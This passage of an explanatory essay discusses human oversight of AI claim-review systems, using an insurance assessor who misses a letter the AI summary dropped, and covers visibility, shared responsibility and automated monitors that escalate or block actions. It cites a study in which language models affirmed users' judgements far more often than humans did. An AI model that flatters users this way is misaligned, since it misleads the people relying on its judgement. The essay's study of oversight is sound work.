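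Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They found that developers tend to offer ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to use them well. The assessor was able to reject the denial but had no indication that she should.

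Showing the assessor everything would give her too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. If the assessor could click on "no physiotherapy on file" and see a list of the documents searched, with two marked unreadable, she could find the problem within her two minutes.

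Users can also prevent some errors before the AI starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers anticipate an agent's likely mistakes, configure it to avoid them and revise its plans. But it is hard to know how much guidance to give. The biologists debated how much of the scientific method to put in their instructions. The agent might make bad assumptions if they included too little, but they would be doing its work if they included too much. The assessor has no such control because other people configured the system before her first case.

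Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others helped cause, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. To avoid this, they want organisations to decide in advance who can halt the system and demand a review, and to give those people the time and training to do it. They also want organisations to insist on access to the supplier's records after a failure. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, so it shows how such errors can stay hidden but not how common they are.

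### The people around the assessor

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships between people as well as the link between person and machine. Drawing on research into fields such as radiology, policing and law, Banks treats expertise as something people create and maintain by working with others. An overseer's ability therefore depends partly on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people the decisions affect.

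AI may weaken the first of these, because a confident score or a well-written answer can make people less likely to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. Someone used to constant agreement may find a critical colleague harder to tolerate.

In the example, a colleague might have known that this clinic always sends scanned letters. A developer who had watched the assessors work might have noticed that unreadable pages disappeared from the summary. The patient and the doctor already had the missing fact. Before making a denial final, the insurer could tell them what seemed to be missing and give them a week to send it. This would delay some correct denials, but it would need no extra skill from the assessor.

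Relationships are harder to write into law than an override button, and sharing oversight among many people can make it less clear who is responsible. An insurer that shared oversight this way would still need to name someone who must act when an assessor reports a problem with scanned letters.

### Leaving the routine checks to software

Others would have automated reviewers do the routine checks and keep people for consequential decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that people should design the oversight process and AI should carry it out, with managers deciding when an AI may act alone, when it must escalate and when it must stop. Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement.

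The case for this is that software can check every file without getting tired, and in Anthropic's experiment an automated checker was far better than people at blocking dangerous commands. This approach also puts responsibility on the managers who choose the limits. Unlike the assessor, they can see error rates across thousands of cases and have the power to change the process.

Checking whether a file contains a physiotherapy letter is routine, unlike deciding whether a patient needs surgery. A second program could search each file for the evidence listed as missing in the denial, and flag any file with pages it can't read. But it would miss the same letter if it used the first program's text-reading software and didn't report unreadable pages.

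If the check flags 30 of the assessor's 240 cases and she spends ten minutes on each, she would probably find the letter, but she would have only three hours left for the other 210 cases, or about 51 seconds each. That may still be a better use of her day. In California, though, each of those 210 patients is also entitled to a decision by a professional who has considered their medical history. To meet that requirement, the insurer would have to hire more professionals or propose fewer denials, not just have software choose which histories she reads.
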